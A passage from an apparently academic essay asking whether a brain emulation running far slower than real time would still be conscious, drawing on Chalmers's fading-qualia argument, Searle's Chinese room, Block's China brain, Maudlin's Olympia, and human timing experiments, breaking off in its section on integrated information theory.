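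Dennett's doubts about digital hardware rest on a guess that molecules inside each neuron process information that affects when it fires. If they do, the brain could perform many more operations per second than the 10¹⁵ estimated by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, a rate already 100,000 times faster than the parallel computers of the 1980s. A computer chip simulating those molecules would be larger than they are and might not keep up. The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that molecules couldn't contribute in this way, because signals from single molecules would have to spread and build up before they could affect a spike, which would lose the time they had saved. Dennett concedes that the argument is inconclusive.

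Fugaku can perform hundreds of times more operations per second than Sejnowski's figure, yet its detailed simulation of a mouse cortex ran far slower than living tissue. This partly supports Dennett, since simulating a brain can take far more operations than the brain itself seems to perform. The result doesn't show that the brain uses all the simulated detail, and simpler models of the fly already run faster than real time.

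Dennett also said that if he ever met something with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, he would bet that an organic brain was controlling it. AI systems on digital chips now hold spoken conversations at normal speed, which undercuts the conversational part of that bet. But these systems don't simulate neurons, so it is still an open question whether an emulation of a human brain could keep up.

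### When timing is part of the task

Dennett treats speed as something a program needs to be useful. Ritchie and Klein go further and argue that timing can help define what a machine is computing. Philosophers usually describe a computation as a series of steps that turns inputs into outputs. An adding machine works if it gives the right sum, and the description of its steps is the same whether it uses gears or transistors.

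Their counterexample is the version of Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a games console with a slow processor. The console had too little memory to store a whole picture, so the program had to prepare each line of the maze while the television was drawing it. The television drew a line every 63.6 microseconds and couldn't be paused. The graphics chip was designed to draw matching left and right halves, but the halves of the maze stopped matching once Pac-Man had eaten some of the dots, so the program had to change the chip's settings while the beam was partway across the screen. There was no time to draw round dots, so the Atari version has rectangular ones.

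A different program could produce the same picture data from the same joystick moves and still ruin the game by producing it too late. If it produced the data too early, it could change the settings before the beam had finished with the old ones. Ritchie and Klein conclude that timing is part of the correct output in this case, and that an account of the steps alone can't explain why the program works.

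One might object that timing is only a limit on the hardware, like cost or size, and that if timing belongs in the account of a computation, so does the machine's beauty. One reply is that an ugly, expensive adding machine still adds correctly, whereas a Pac-Man program that falls out of step with the television's electron beam fails at its task. A more technical objection treats timing as ordinary data. The machine computes the pair (*A*, *T*), where *A* is the answer and *T* is the time at which it is due, and this pair is as abstract as any other output. The reply is that knowing when an answer is due doesn't explain how a machine reliably delivers it on time.

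This is a good answer about explanation, but it doesn't settle which clock *T* refers to. Suppose a modern computer simulates both the console and the television at a tenth of normal speed. The simulated beam takes 636 wall-clock microseconds to draw a line, the simulated processor has ten times as long to prepare it, and the picture comes out right. Only a human player would notice the slowdown. Ritchie and Klein describe real-time computing as sensitive to absolute time, but in their example the television sets the deadlines, so slowing the television also delays the deadlines.

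They suggest that the brain is also a computer with real-time deadlines, and use this to answer critics who say computational theories of the mind ignore time. If they are right, a slow emulation connected to a normal body isn't performing the brain's task correctly. But inside an emulation that includes the body, every deadline stretches with *r*, so the brain still meets them all. To argue that the slow emulation still computes the wrong thing, someone would need a deadline that, unlike those in Pac-Man, stays fixed even when everything connected to the brain slows down.

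### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

The best-known argument that a computer could have human experience also depends on the simulation running in real time. In *After Life*, the roboticist Moravec (1989) imagines a robot surgeon operating on a patient who is awake. The surgeon scans the top layer of the brain, writes a program to simulate it, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue. The patient can then press a button that lets the simulation take over from that layer for a moment. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves on to the next layer, continuing until the skull is empty and the patient's mind is in the computer.

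The computer's speed control is set to "slow" during the operation, so that the simulation stays synchronised with what remains of the brain. Afterwards the patient turns it to "fast" and thinks a thousand times faster. The button therefore tests the simulation only at *r* = 1, because no brain is left to compare it with by the time the speed changes.

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, the philosopher Chalmers (1995) uses this kind of story to argue that two systems with the same detailed functional organisation have the same experience, whatever they are made of. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He describes functional organisation by listing a system's parts, the states each part can be in, and how each state depends on earlier states and inputs.

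The fading argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a silicon copy of a person has the same organisation but no experience.
2. Replace the person's neurons with chips one at a time, where each chip does exactly what its neuron did. The organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the way, experience must either stop suddenly or fade.
4. If it stops suddenly, swapping one neuron can switch off a whole field of experience, which would be unlike any other law of nature.
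5. If it fades, there is somebody halfway along who sees a pale pink, sincerely reports a vivid red, and is thinking as clearly as ever.
6. Both outcomes are so implausible that the silicon copy probably does have experience.

The dancing argument is meant to show that the copy's experience is also of the same kind. If replacing neurons with silicon changed an experience of red into one of blue, two stages in the series would differ noticeably in experience even though at most a tenth of the brain had changed between them. Chalmers imagines installing the silicon version of that part beside the original, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch repeatedly would make the person's experience alternate between red and blue. But the person would never notice, because everything that could lead them to notice works the same way in both positions.

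Both arguments work only if the chips keep pace with the living neurons around them. If a chip is ten times too slow, a spike due after 2 milliseconds arrives after 20. The neuron in the earlier example fired only when its two inputs arrived within about 2.1 milliseconds of each other. With one input 18 milliseconds late, it doesn't fire, and soon the person's behaviour changes too. The organisation is no longer the same, so the argument doesn't apply. A chip that is too fast doesn't cause this problem, because it can delay the spike.

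Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues that no chip could ever keep pace with living neurons. Neurons affect each other through electric fields as well as synapses, and he thinks a digital device couldn't reproduce all these effects quickly enough. He compares such a device to a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians correctly but takes seconds to do it. Although the fields spread extremely fast, the deadline depends on how quickly a neuron responds to them, and the dynamic clamp experiments suggest that tens of microseconds are enough even for the sodium current. Whether a device could calculate everything relevant in that time is an open question, much like Dennett's question about molecules.

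Chalmers has a partial answer to Parra. He claims only that systems with the same organisation have the same experience. If silicon can't reproduce a neuron's role, then the silicon copy doesn't exist, and his principle could still be true. But in that case his argument wouldn't show that a digital computer could be conscious.

### From a real-time replica to a slow one

If the replacement argument works, it applies only to a replica that runs at biological speed. A simulation at *r* = 0.1 could not have replaced a living brain one piece at a time, so it needs a further argument. Some functionalists restrict their claim in the same way. *Is the mind a program?* defines a "practical" functionalism that applies only to simulations "running at the same speed as base reality".

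Chalmers acknowledges that nobody could expect a circuit from a much slower system to work when swapped into a normal one, so he proposes running the experiment on a version of the slow system sped up to normal speed. The only remaining possibility is that the change of speed itself alters the experience, and he says it would be "quite arbitrary" for speed to invert qualia when nothing else could. This is a judgement of plausibility, and somebody whose theory of consciousness includes physical durations won't share it.

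Elsewhere he suggests replacing each neuron with a tiny person who follows its rules, then having these people take over each other's work until one of them does everything and keeps written records. He concludes that this system would have experience too, but he doesn't address its speed. He puts the number of neurons at 10¹¹. If the last worker could update one neuron per second, a single step of the whole brain would take more than 3,000 years. Either the workers speed up beyond what is physically possible as their numbers fall, or the system becomes too slow to interact with its body long before only one worker is left.

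A fading argument for speed could avoid this problem. It would start with a complete silicon replica at *r* = 1, in a virtual world that slows down with it, and reduce *r* to 0.1 in a thousand small steps. No living tissue would have to wait, and by the scaling proof the replica would make the same reports at every speed. If it has no experience at *r* = 0.1, then its experience either vanished at a single step or faded gradually. If it faded, then at some speed in between the replica was reporting vivid red while experiencing pale pink. Anyone who finds these outcomes unbelievable in Chalmers's original argument has the same reason to reject them here.

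The existing objections also apply here. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doubts that it would be absurd for the person with the switch to miss a real change. If the silicon circuit sends exactly the same signals to the rest of the brain, introspection has no evidence of the change, and we should expect it to fail. Introspection would have no more evidence of a change of speed.

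Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, disputes the claim that if replacing neurons with chips ends an experience, the experience must either fade or vanish suddenly. If an experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain, the replacement preserves the pattern but makes it less and less clear that the thing containing it is a brain. Halfway along, there may be no fact about whether the person still has the original vivid experience, though they definitely have no other. In that case, nobody is sincerely reporting red while seeing pink, and there is no single neuron whose replacement ends the experience. The reply depends on two assumptions that Mogensen calls controversial: that consciousness has vague boundaries, and that it involves patterns across the whole brain.

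Chalmers also says that two systems have the same organisation only if they are in "corresponding states at corresponding times". The slow replica meets this condition if the times are simulated, but not if they are wall-clock times, in which case his principle doesn't apply to it. Someone who prefers the wall-clock reading could adapt Mogensen's reply and hold that an experience requires distant parts of the brain to be active together within some short, imprecise period of physical time. As *r* fell, it would become less clear that the activity counted as simultaneous, and over some range of speeds there would be no fact about whether the replica was having the experience.

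## Whether only the order of the steps matters

The slow replica goes through the same states as the fast one, in the same order. A functionalist who concludes that it also has the same experience has to assume that only the order of the steps matters, not how long each one takes. This assumption comes from the theory of computation.

### A machine without a clock

Alan Turing described the standard model of a computer in 1936. A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a table of rules. Under a typical rule, a machine in state A that reads a 1 writes a 0, moves its head one square to the right and goes into state B. A run of the machine is a list of situations *c*₀, *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, each consisting of the marks on the tape, the position of the head and the current state. The subscripts number the steps in order, but the model doesn't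 specify how long each step takes.

Anyone who builds the machine has to fit those steps into time. If *w*(*k*) is the wall-clock time at which the machine reaches step *k*, the theory requires only that

*w*(*k* + 1) > *w*(*k*).

In a steady run at speed ratio *r*, with steps of d*t* in simulated time, step *k* happens at wall-clock time *w*(*k*) = *k* × d*t*/*r*. A run that slows down under a heavy load has uneven gaps between its steps, and an interrupted run has one very long gap. By Turing's definition, all three runs are the same computation.

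Whether speed matters depends on the kind of functionalism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) says that people often confuse two kinds. Functionalists in general define a mental state by its causes and effects, so pain might be the state that injury produces and that leads to wincing. Computational functionalists add that the relevant causes and effects are steps in a computation. A functionalist of the general kind can include durations, for instance by requiring the wince to come within a second of the injury. A computational functionalist who uses Turing's definition of computation can't, because that definition doesn't include durations. On this view, the same computation must produce the same experience whether *r* is 1, 0.1 or a trillionth.

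Campero and colleagues think a computational functionalist could give up this conclusion without losing much. Making correct timing part of the computation, as Ritchie and Klein propose, would contradict the wording of some definitions of the view but keep its central idea. However, if the timing has to be correct only by the simulated clock, the revised view still allows every value of *r*.

Most functional theories of consciousness require the timing to be right only in simulated time. *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (Shiller, 2023) uses global workspace theory as its example. On this theory, the brain has many specialised systems that share information through a central store, and information becomes conscious when it enters the store and goes out to the other systems. Timing matters because the information has to stay in the store long enough for those systems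 to pick it up. Suppose a sight stays there for 300 milliseconds and the speech system needs 50 milliseconds to read it. At *r* = 0.1, the sight stays for three wall-clock seconds and the speech system needs half a second, so the sight still lasts six times as long as it needs to. If only the speech system slowed down, it would need 500 milliseconds, and the sight would be gone before it finished.

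Higher-order thought theory works the same way. It holds that a mental state is conscious when the system has a suitable thought about being in that state. The thought has to occur while the state lasts, and a uniform slowdown lengthens both by the same factor.

Shiller notes that a person can accept workspace theory without being a functionalist. A workspace might produce consciousness in human brains even if the same arrangement in another material wouldn't. Someone who reads the theory as a description of human brains has no reason to drop its millisecond timings.

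### Machines that seem too slow to think

Philosophers have often tried to discredit functionalism by describing a machine that carries out the right steps but seems obviously mindless. These machines are nearly always slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises an early example from a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich. In the story, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium spend four hours doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking isn't thinking.

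In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself alone in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese and can recognise the characters only by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, and he concludes that a computer running the same program wouldn't either.

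In 1978, Ned Block imagined giving every citizen of China a list of telephone numbers. When a citizen's phone rings, they call the people on their list, and the calls follow the same pattern as the firing of neurons in somebody who is in pain. Block asked whether the whole population could plausibly be in pain when none of its members was. If each call takes 10 seconds and stands for a spike that takes 2 milliseconds to arrive, *r* is 1/5,000.

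A single person with a pencil would be much slower. In 1948 Turing wrote a chess program for what he called a paper machine, meaning a human who follows written instructions and need not know how to play. A person could simulate a brain the same way. One simulated second of Shiu and colleagues' fly model, in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, takes about 1.3 billion neuron updates. A person doing one update per minute, without sleep, would need 2,400 years. Shiller describes a publisher that prints an atlas of a single brain every year, showing the state of each neuron. The editors work out each edition from the one before. If each edition moves the brain forward by 0.1 milliseconds, a simulated second takes 10,000 years.

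| Machine | What does the work | Time for one simulated second | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block's nation | People with telephones | 83 minutes | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Fly brain on paper | One person with a pencil | 2,400 years | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Shiller's atlas | Editors and printed books | 10,000 years | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Human brain on paper (10¹¹ neurons) | One person with a pencil | 1.9 billion years | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

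All these machines are both slow and made of strange parts, so it is hard to tell which of the two makes them seem mindless. The two go together because people and paper can't work at the speed of neurons, and large machines are also limited by the speed of light. If two of Block's citizens are 5,000 kilometres apart, a message between them takes at least 17 milliseconds. If it stands for a spike that takes 2 milliseconds, *r* can't exceed 0.12, even if the citizens respond instantly. Salom reasons in the other direction, from slowness to strange parts. Once he has argued that a computer can be arbitrarily slow, he is free to build it from anything, and he replaces the supercomputer with symbols in sand and a wooden head.

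### Turning one knob at a time

Douglas Hofstadter's commentary on Searle's paper in *The Mind's I* (1981) offers a way to consider slowness separately from the other strange features of these thought experiments. He treats each experiment as a setting of five knobs, which control the material, the level of detail, the physical size, the size and nature of the "demon" that carries out the steps, and the demon's speed. In Searle's room, the material is paper, and a human demon performs one operation every few seconds.

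The philosopher John Haugeland had already proposed a case with very different settings, in which a woman's neurons can no longer release the chemicals that pass signals between them. Whenever a neuron should have sent a signal, a tiny demon in her brain stimulates the next cell in the right way. The demon moves between synapses in trillionths of a second and never falls behind. Searle accepted that this woman still thinks, because her neurons have the right causal powers and only "need some help from the demon".

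Hofstadter then enlarges the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and slows the demon to a human pace. He suggests that anyone who attributed thoughts to her before should still do so. But this changes her size and the demon's as well as the speed. A cleaner test would change only the speed. Suppose the original tiny demon takes a second over each synapse, and everything else in the woman's body and surroundings stops while it works. Her neurons still have the same causal powers. If Searle based his claim that she thinks on those powers, he needs another reason to conclude that she has stopped thinking.

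The opposite test is to speed up Searle's room until it answers as quickly as a person. The man inside still recognises the characters only by shape, so the extra speed makes Searle's argument no stronger or weaker. He aimed it at ordinary electronic computers, in particular those running a program by Roger Schank that answered questions about stories set in restaurants. He says much the same about a room in which the man opens and closes water valves arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, since his verdict depends on what the parts are rather than how fast they work.

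Block's example is less clear. Campero and colleagues ask whether it shows that no engineered system can be conscious, or only that the parts of a conscious system can't be too far apart or too slow. The second reading would make speed important. But anyone who finds it absurd that telephone calls could add up to a pain would probably find it just as absurd if each call took 2 milliseconds. Shiller suggests that the problem is spatial. In his version, the citizens stand apart and communicate by radio, so the nation might fail a requirement that the material behind each working part be connected. He adds that human brains might fail it too.

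Slowness affects how easily people can imagine a mind in the machine. Hofstadter points out that Searle's demon is about our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed, whereas the simulated Chinese speaker might produce one answer per century, so it is natural to take the demon's side. In a film of the room played fast enough, the demon would be an invisible blur and the answers would sound like conversation. The viewer's sympathies might well change even though nothing in the room had, so an impression that depends on the film's speed is poor evidence about what is in the room.

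The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a similar complaint, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He borrows an example from Paul and Patricia Churchland, in which someone waves a magnet, sees no light, and concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. Pinker thinks Searle makes the same mistake by slowing mental computation until people no longer recognise it as understanding.

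The comparison can also support the view that speed matters. Waving a magnet five times per second produces electromagnetic waves about 60,000 kilometres long, but no visible light. If consciousness is to computation as visible light is to electromagnetic waves, slow computation lacks consciousness. Pinker gives a good reason to distrust the sense of absurdity, but it doesn't establish that a slow machine understands anything.

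The philosopher Tim Maudlin, himself a critic of computational theories of consciousness, denies that extreme slowness rules out thought or consciousness. The encyclopedia gives the example of aliens who process information a thousand times faster than people do. Meeting them wouldn't show that humans had never understood their own languages. A human conversation would look to these aliens like one at *r* = 0.001, so if slowness by an observer's standards ruled out a mind, humans would have to accept that they had none.

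Not everyone shares the intuitions about strange parts, either. When Shiller published a summary of his work, one reader replied that all the examples seemed conscious to him. Shiller answered that he doesn't much trust intuitions about such cases, but that there is little else to go on.

### Slowing a mind by one per cent at a time

An argument for the order-only premise can avoid strange parts by changing only the speed. The fading argument for speed did this with a silicon replica, and a simpler version relies only on each change being small. Suppose an emulation at *r* = 1 has the experience of hearing a sentence, and an operator runs the sentence again 1% slower, with matched input. It is hard to believe that such a small change could matter. If a 1% reduction never matters, the experience should stay the same however many times the operator repeats the reduction. It takes about 230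 reductions to reach *r* = 0.1, and about 2,400 to reach a speed at which one simulated second takes a thousand years.

Some evidence suggests that small changes in speed are harmless near normal speed. The hot bath in Van Maanen and colleagues' study probably sped up some of the men's brain processes, and the men stayed conscious. But the argument also requires a 1% reduction to be harmless at *r* = 0.01 and at *r* = 0.000001, where there is no evidence from living brains.

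Harmless steps can add up, as they do when a film projector gradually slows down. At 24 pictures per second, people see smooth movement. If somebody slows the projector by 1% at a time, no viewer can tell one setting from the next, but after a little over 300 reductions it shows one picture per second and the movement has gone. This happens because the viewer's visual system doesn't slow down with the projector. The gradual argument fails in the same way if experience depends on some physical process with a fixed timescale. The computation has no fixed timescale, since *r* multiplies every rate. So anyone who claims that a 1% reduction can never matter has already assumed the order-only premise that only the computation counts.

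The emulation's reports can't settle the matter, because they are the same at every speed. But anyone who rejects the premise has to explain what determines the speeds at which experience ends abruptly, fades or becomes indeterminate as *r* falls. If experience ends near *r* = 0.05, they should be able to say which physical process becomes too slow there and why experience depends on how long that process takes by the wall clock.

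Reducing *r* by 1% at a time never brings it to zero, so even if the argument succeeds completely, it leaves open what happens when a simulation stops.

### Pauses and very slow clocks

Campero and colleagues quote two questions from Shiller about pauses in computation. If somebody pauses a computation mid-experience for 1,000 years, does the experience stretch across the gap, or does the subject feel nothing during it? And if a computer's clock ticks once every 1,000 years, would its experiences come and go with the ticks?

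If only the order of the steps matters, the pause changes nothing for the subject, because it neither adds nor removes a step. On the slow clock, a syllable that lasts 250 simulated milliseconds takes 2,500 steps of 0.1 simulated milliseconds, and each step may take many ticks. No single tick contains the experience of a syllable, just as no single note contains a melody. A functionalist can therefore deny that the subject has a little experience at each tick and none in between.

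Someone can reject both answers by requiring that a conscious system never stop. This condition wouldn't exclude a living brain or an analog circuit that ran slowly, because each process would continue at a reduced rate. It would exclude most digital computers at any speed. In an ordinary processor, signals travel through the circuits and settle during each tick, and the circuits then wait for the next one, so a chip that ticks a billion times per second also stops a billion times per second. Lowering the clock rate lengthens each wait but doesn't slow the settling.

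A looser condition could allow short stops and forbid long ones. Suppose a stop can last at most a tenth of a second, and a program computes each 0.1-millisecond step in one quick burst. The program breaks the limit when *r* falls below 0.001. The condition then excludes a uniformly slow simulation, but it would allow one at the same *r* that spread its work evenly. It also introduces its own wall-clock duration, and its defender has to explain why a tenth of a second is short enough and two-tenths isn't.

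Pauses also occur when several programs share a machine. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, discusses the clusters of graphics chips that run large language models, which often interweave the computations for many different replies. If each computation would be conscious on its own, it is unclear what to say when they take turns. Drawing on debates about personal identity, he sets out two coherent positions, that many minds can share a cluster and that a cluster has at most one. Ten emulations taking turns on a chip that could run any one of them in real time would each have an *r* of about 0.1. If a mind can't share its hardware, they would not have separate experiences, but that rule would not exclude experience in a single emulation running alone at the same speed.

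### Replacing the material

Another kind of break is in what the system is made of. Shiller imagines a machine that takes in a frozen human brain, pulls it apart, and builds a new frozen brain out of fresh atoms. The new brain is in the state the old one would have reached a moment later if it hadn't been frozen. The machine then does the same to the new brain, and so on. The series of brains goes through the right states in the right order, but Shiller thinks it may have no unified experience, or no experience at all.

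The condition that would exclude this series is continuity of material, which requires the things that play each part in the system to stay mostly the same over time. Computers often break this condition at normal speed, because the operating system may store the same part of a program in different memory cells from one moment to the next. An emulation that kept each neuron in its own fixed memory cells would satisfy it at *r* = 1 and at *r* = 0.1. Extreme slowness could break the condition indirectly, because a run that took thousands of years per simulated second would outlast its chips. Gradual repairs might be acceptable, because the atoms in living neurons are also replaced gradually.

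Shiller proposes another condition, called causal integration. Neurons act on each other directly, whereas the numbers that represent them in a computer sit in memory until a processor changes them. The ink in his brain atlas is just as passive, since the editors do all the work. Publishing the atlas faster wouldn't make the ink more active, so this objection doesn't depend on speed either.

### Brains scattered in space and time

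Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain* (1981) removes the connections between neurons instead. Friends of a dying man keep his brain alive in a bath and give him pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. When an accident splits the brain in two, they connect the halves with wires and later by radio. Then they attach a device to each half that supplies the signals the other half would have sent. The halves no longer depend on each other, so they don't seem to need to run at the same time. Eventually each neuron is in its own bath, far from the others, and fires on its own schedule.

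*Minds and Material Composition*, which places this story in the same tradition as Block's nation, asks whether the thing that has an experience is exactly the collection of neurons whose firing makes up that experience. The last stage of the story is a problem for anyone who says yes, because all the firings still happen. The paper is concerned with neurons that together have the right intrinsic properties, and one solution is to require more of the collection than firing, most obviously that one neuron's firing must cause the next one's.

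This causal condition holds while the radio link works and fails once the devices replace it. Distance alone does not violate it. Slowing a brain down would allow it to be spread out with its connections intact. At biological speed, a signal that must arrive within 2 milliseconds can travel at most 600 kilometres. If one half of the brain were on Earth and the other on the Moon, a radio signal between them would take about 1.3 seconds, so the brain could keep its 2-millisecond delays in simulated time if *r* were about 1/640. Uniform slowing preserves every causal connection, and at this distance it is the only way to do so.

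In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), a simulated copy of a man counts to ten while the computer computes the moments of the count out of order. The copy notices nothing unusual. Egan's characters take this as a hint that a mind's moments might not need to be arranged in any particular way in the physical world.

Such an experiment is hard to carry out because a program computes each state from the one before. It can't compute the copy saying "eight" until it has the state in which the copy has just said "seven". It could load that state from a stored earlier run, but that run went through the whole count in the normal order, and the copy's memory of saying "seven" comes from it. If the copy reports that the count felt normal, it may be describing the earlier run.

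In the shuffled run, each stored state still causes the state that the program computes from it, but the causal chain breaks whenever the program jumps to another stored state. Requiring each state in a run to cause the next would therefore exclude the shuffled run. A paused run would meet this requirement because the computer resumes from the state it saved, and a uniformly slow run would meet it too.

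The requirement should concern causes rather than wall-clock order, because ordinary simulations often compute events out of order. In the fly model, a spike takes 18 steps to affect another neuron, so a program could compute all 18 steps for one neuron before starting on its neighbour and get the same results as if it had alternated between them. Order without causation isn't enough either. Campero and colleagues mention an algorithm written out along a wall, where the states follow one another from left to right but nothing runs. The premise that only order matters is more plausible if "order" means causal order.

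### Replaying a recording

Suppose an operator records every spike in an emulation while it listens to a sentence, then disconnects the simulated neurons from each other and makes each one fire according to the recording. The spikes occur in the same order and with the same spacing, but they would do so even if the speaker had said a different word. Most functionalists would say that the replay computes nothing, despite preserving the order of the steps, because a computation must also give the right results for other inputs.

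Maudlin turned this into an argument against computational theories of consciousness in a 1989 paper, *Computation and Consciousness*. His machine, Olympia, consists of water and buckets. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take a computation that is supposed to produce an experience, and work out everything that happens in one particular run.
2. Build a simple machine that goes through the activity of that run in a fixed sequence. It would do the same whatever the input, so it isn't performing the computation.
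3. Attach spare machinery that would take over and do the right thing if anything in the run were different. The whole system now performs the computation.
4. Run it on the original input. Nothing is different, so the spare machinery never moves.
5. If experience depends only on what actually happens, the spare machinery can't affect it. But the spare machinery makes the difference between computing and not computing, so the computation can't be what produces the experience.

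A functionalist can reply that what the system would have done under other conditions does matter. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026) includes this requirement in its definition of implementation. Under that definition, a physical system implements a computation only if its states change in the right way across the whole range of inputs and disturbances for which the computation is defined, so matching one recorded run is not enough.

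It is hard to explain how machinery that does nothing can affect an experience. Campero and colleagues mention an argument by the philosopher Colin Klein. Anaesthetics presumably work by stopping processes that would otherwise have occurred, so blocking a neuron that was going to stay silent anyway shouldn't make any difference. One reply is that a neuron's silence can carry information, as a zero does in a list of numbers. That reply works for a silent neuron that other neurons are connected to and respond to, but it seems less convincing for Olympia's spare buckets, which the running part of the machine never uses.

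Whichever side is right, the dispute doesn't count against a slow emulation. A replay has the same defect at full speed as at a tenth of the speed. A slow emulation that computes its states doesn't have that defect, because the scaling proof holds for every possible input stream, not only the one that arrived. If the speaker had said a different word, the slow emulation would have gone through the same states as the fast one.

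The mathematics in Kanai and Ma's paper makes this easy to check. They begin by describing a state *x* through the function

*b*ₓ(*w*) = *o*(*δ*\*(*x*, *w*)).

Here *w* is any possible sequence of inputs, *δ*\* gives the state the system reaches after that sequence, and *o* gives its output in that state. Two states count as the same if they lead to the same outputs for every *w*. Because *w* gives the order of the inputs but not their times, two runs that differ only in *r* have the same description.

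Kanai and Ma argue that outputs alone aren't enough for consciousness, because a large enough table of stored answers could match them. Shiller describes such a machine, which stores the state of a brain as a single number and looks up the next number in a table. It would respond correctly to any input, but it has no separate neurons to disturb. Kanai and Ma therefore also compare how systems respond when someone interferes with their internal parts. A slow emulation also passes this test if the interference is slowed to match. A pulse that lasts 1 millisecond at *r* = 1 has to last 10 wall-clock milliseconds at *r* = 0.1, or the experimenter is applying a different disturbance.

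A critic could instead describe what would have happened by the wall clock. By that clock, the slow emulation would have cried out too late, like the android with its finger in the door. This is a real difference between a slow run and a fast one, but it affects experience only under a theory of consciousness in which wall-clock time matters.

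## Theories on which physical time matters

Some theories of consciousness require a ratio between timings, for instance that visual information stay in the brain's workspace several times longer than other systems need to read it. An emulation that slows every process equally preserves that ratio. A theory could instead require an absolute duration or rate, such as firing that repeats 40 times per second by a clock outside the simulation, and a slow emulation could fail that requirement. Other theories require a certain kind of hardware, and for them the timing inside a simulation makes no difference.

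A simple test is to apply the theory to one digital emulation, with matched input, at *r* = 1 and at *r* = 0.1. If the theory allows consciousness at both speeds, it requires only the right timing ratios. If it allows consciousness only at *r* = 1, it requires absolute timing. If it rules out consciousness at both speeds, the obstacle is the hardware, and a faster computer won't help.

An absolute time requirement can be a minimum or a maximum, with opposite effects. Suppose consciously seeing something depends on a burst of brain activity that lasts 300 simulated milliseconds, 15 times the 20-millisecond time constant of the neurons in the fly model.

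| Requirement on the burst | *r* = 0.1 (3,000 ms by the wall clock) | *r* = 1 (300 ms) | *r* = 10 (30 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 time constants | Met | Met | Met |
| At least 200 wall-clock ms | Met | Met | Not met |
| At most 450 wall-clock ms | Not met | Met | Met |

Evidence that consciousness takes time to develop might therefore count against a fast emulation, but it can't count against a slow one. A theory can exclude a slow emulation only if it sets a maximum time for consciousness to develop.

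### What human timing experiments can show

Most of the durations in this debate come from experiments on when people become conscious of a stimulus. Supporters of global workspace theory think this happens through ignition, a sudden, self-sustaining spread of activity across the brain. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene (2007), in *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness*, flashed a digit on a screen and, 16 to 100 milliseconds later, showed letters that could mask it. People usually missed the digit unless the gap between them was longer than about 50 milliseconds. Scalp recordings showed considerable visual processing in the first 250 milliseconds even when people reported seeing nothing. The activity that matched their reports came after about 270 milliseconds and covered frontal, parietal and temporal areas.

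Sergent, Baillet and Dehaene found a similar delay in 2005 using the attentional blink, in which people who are busy with one target miss a word that appears soon after it. Brain responses to seen and missed words were alike until around 270 milliseconds.

The delay may overstate how long consciousness takes. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, warn that some supposed signatures of consciousness may reflect the later process of reporting it. One such signature, the P300 wave, can be absent from the front of the brain while people dream.

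An older result suggests a minimum duration. In the 1960s, the physiologist Benjamin Libet stimulated the exposed brains of awake surgical patients with weak electrical pulses. Near the weakest strength that could produce a sensation, the pulses had to continue for about half a second for the patients to feel anything.

Michael Herzog's group has measured how long the brain combines information before people can report it. In *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (2019), Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog showed people a vertical line, followed by pairs of lines that appeared progressively further out on either side, so that two streams seemed to spread from the centre. If the two halves of one line were slightly offset, the other lines in the stream looked offset too. If a later line was offset in the opposite direction, the two offsets largely cancelled, and observers couldn't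 report them separately. This happened across gaps of up to 450 milliseconds, depending on the observer. But two offsets close together in time stayed separate if they fell in different windows, which suggests that the brain processes the stream one window at a time. Herzog and his colleagues conclude that processing within each window is unconscious and that a conscious percept comes at the end. A sceptic could answer that the observers experienced each offset as it happened but lost the separate memories before they could report them.

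These results cannot show whether the requirement is a ratio or an absolute duration. Every subject's brain ran at about *r* = 1, where 450 simulated milliseconds take 450 wall-clock milliseconds, so "the window lasts 450 milliseconds" and "the window lasts about 22 time constants" fit the data equally well. Body temperature can change the speed of a living brain, but only over a narrow range.

Testing an emulation at several speeds wouldn't settle the matter either, because its reports would be the same at every speed. At *r* = 0.1, it would combine offsets presented up to 4.5 wall-clock seconds apart. A functionalist would take this as evidence that the window scales with the brain, while someone who believes in a fixed maximum could say that no experience accompanied the reports.

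Experiments can show which ratios between the speeds of brain processes matter by changing the speed of one process and leaving the others alone. The anaesthetic propofol, for example, prolongs the currents at inhibitory synapses without slowing the whole brain. But an argument that a simulated mind must run at a particular absolute speed has to come from a theory that gives some physical process a fixed timescale and explains why experience depends on it.

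### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, identifies an experience with the way the parts of a physical system affect one another. In outline, the analysis works like this:

1. Take the system's physical elements, such as neurons or transistors, and work out how the present state of each element, and of each combination of elements, constrains the system's probable past and future states.
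2. Cut the system where the cut makes the least difference, and measure how much those constraints change. The result is the integrated information, Φ. It is zero if the parts do everything the whole does.
3. Repeat this for every set of elements and every grain of time, from microseconds to hours. Where candidates overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

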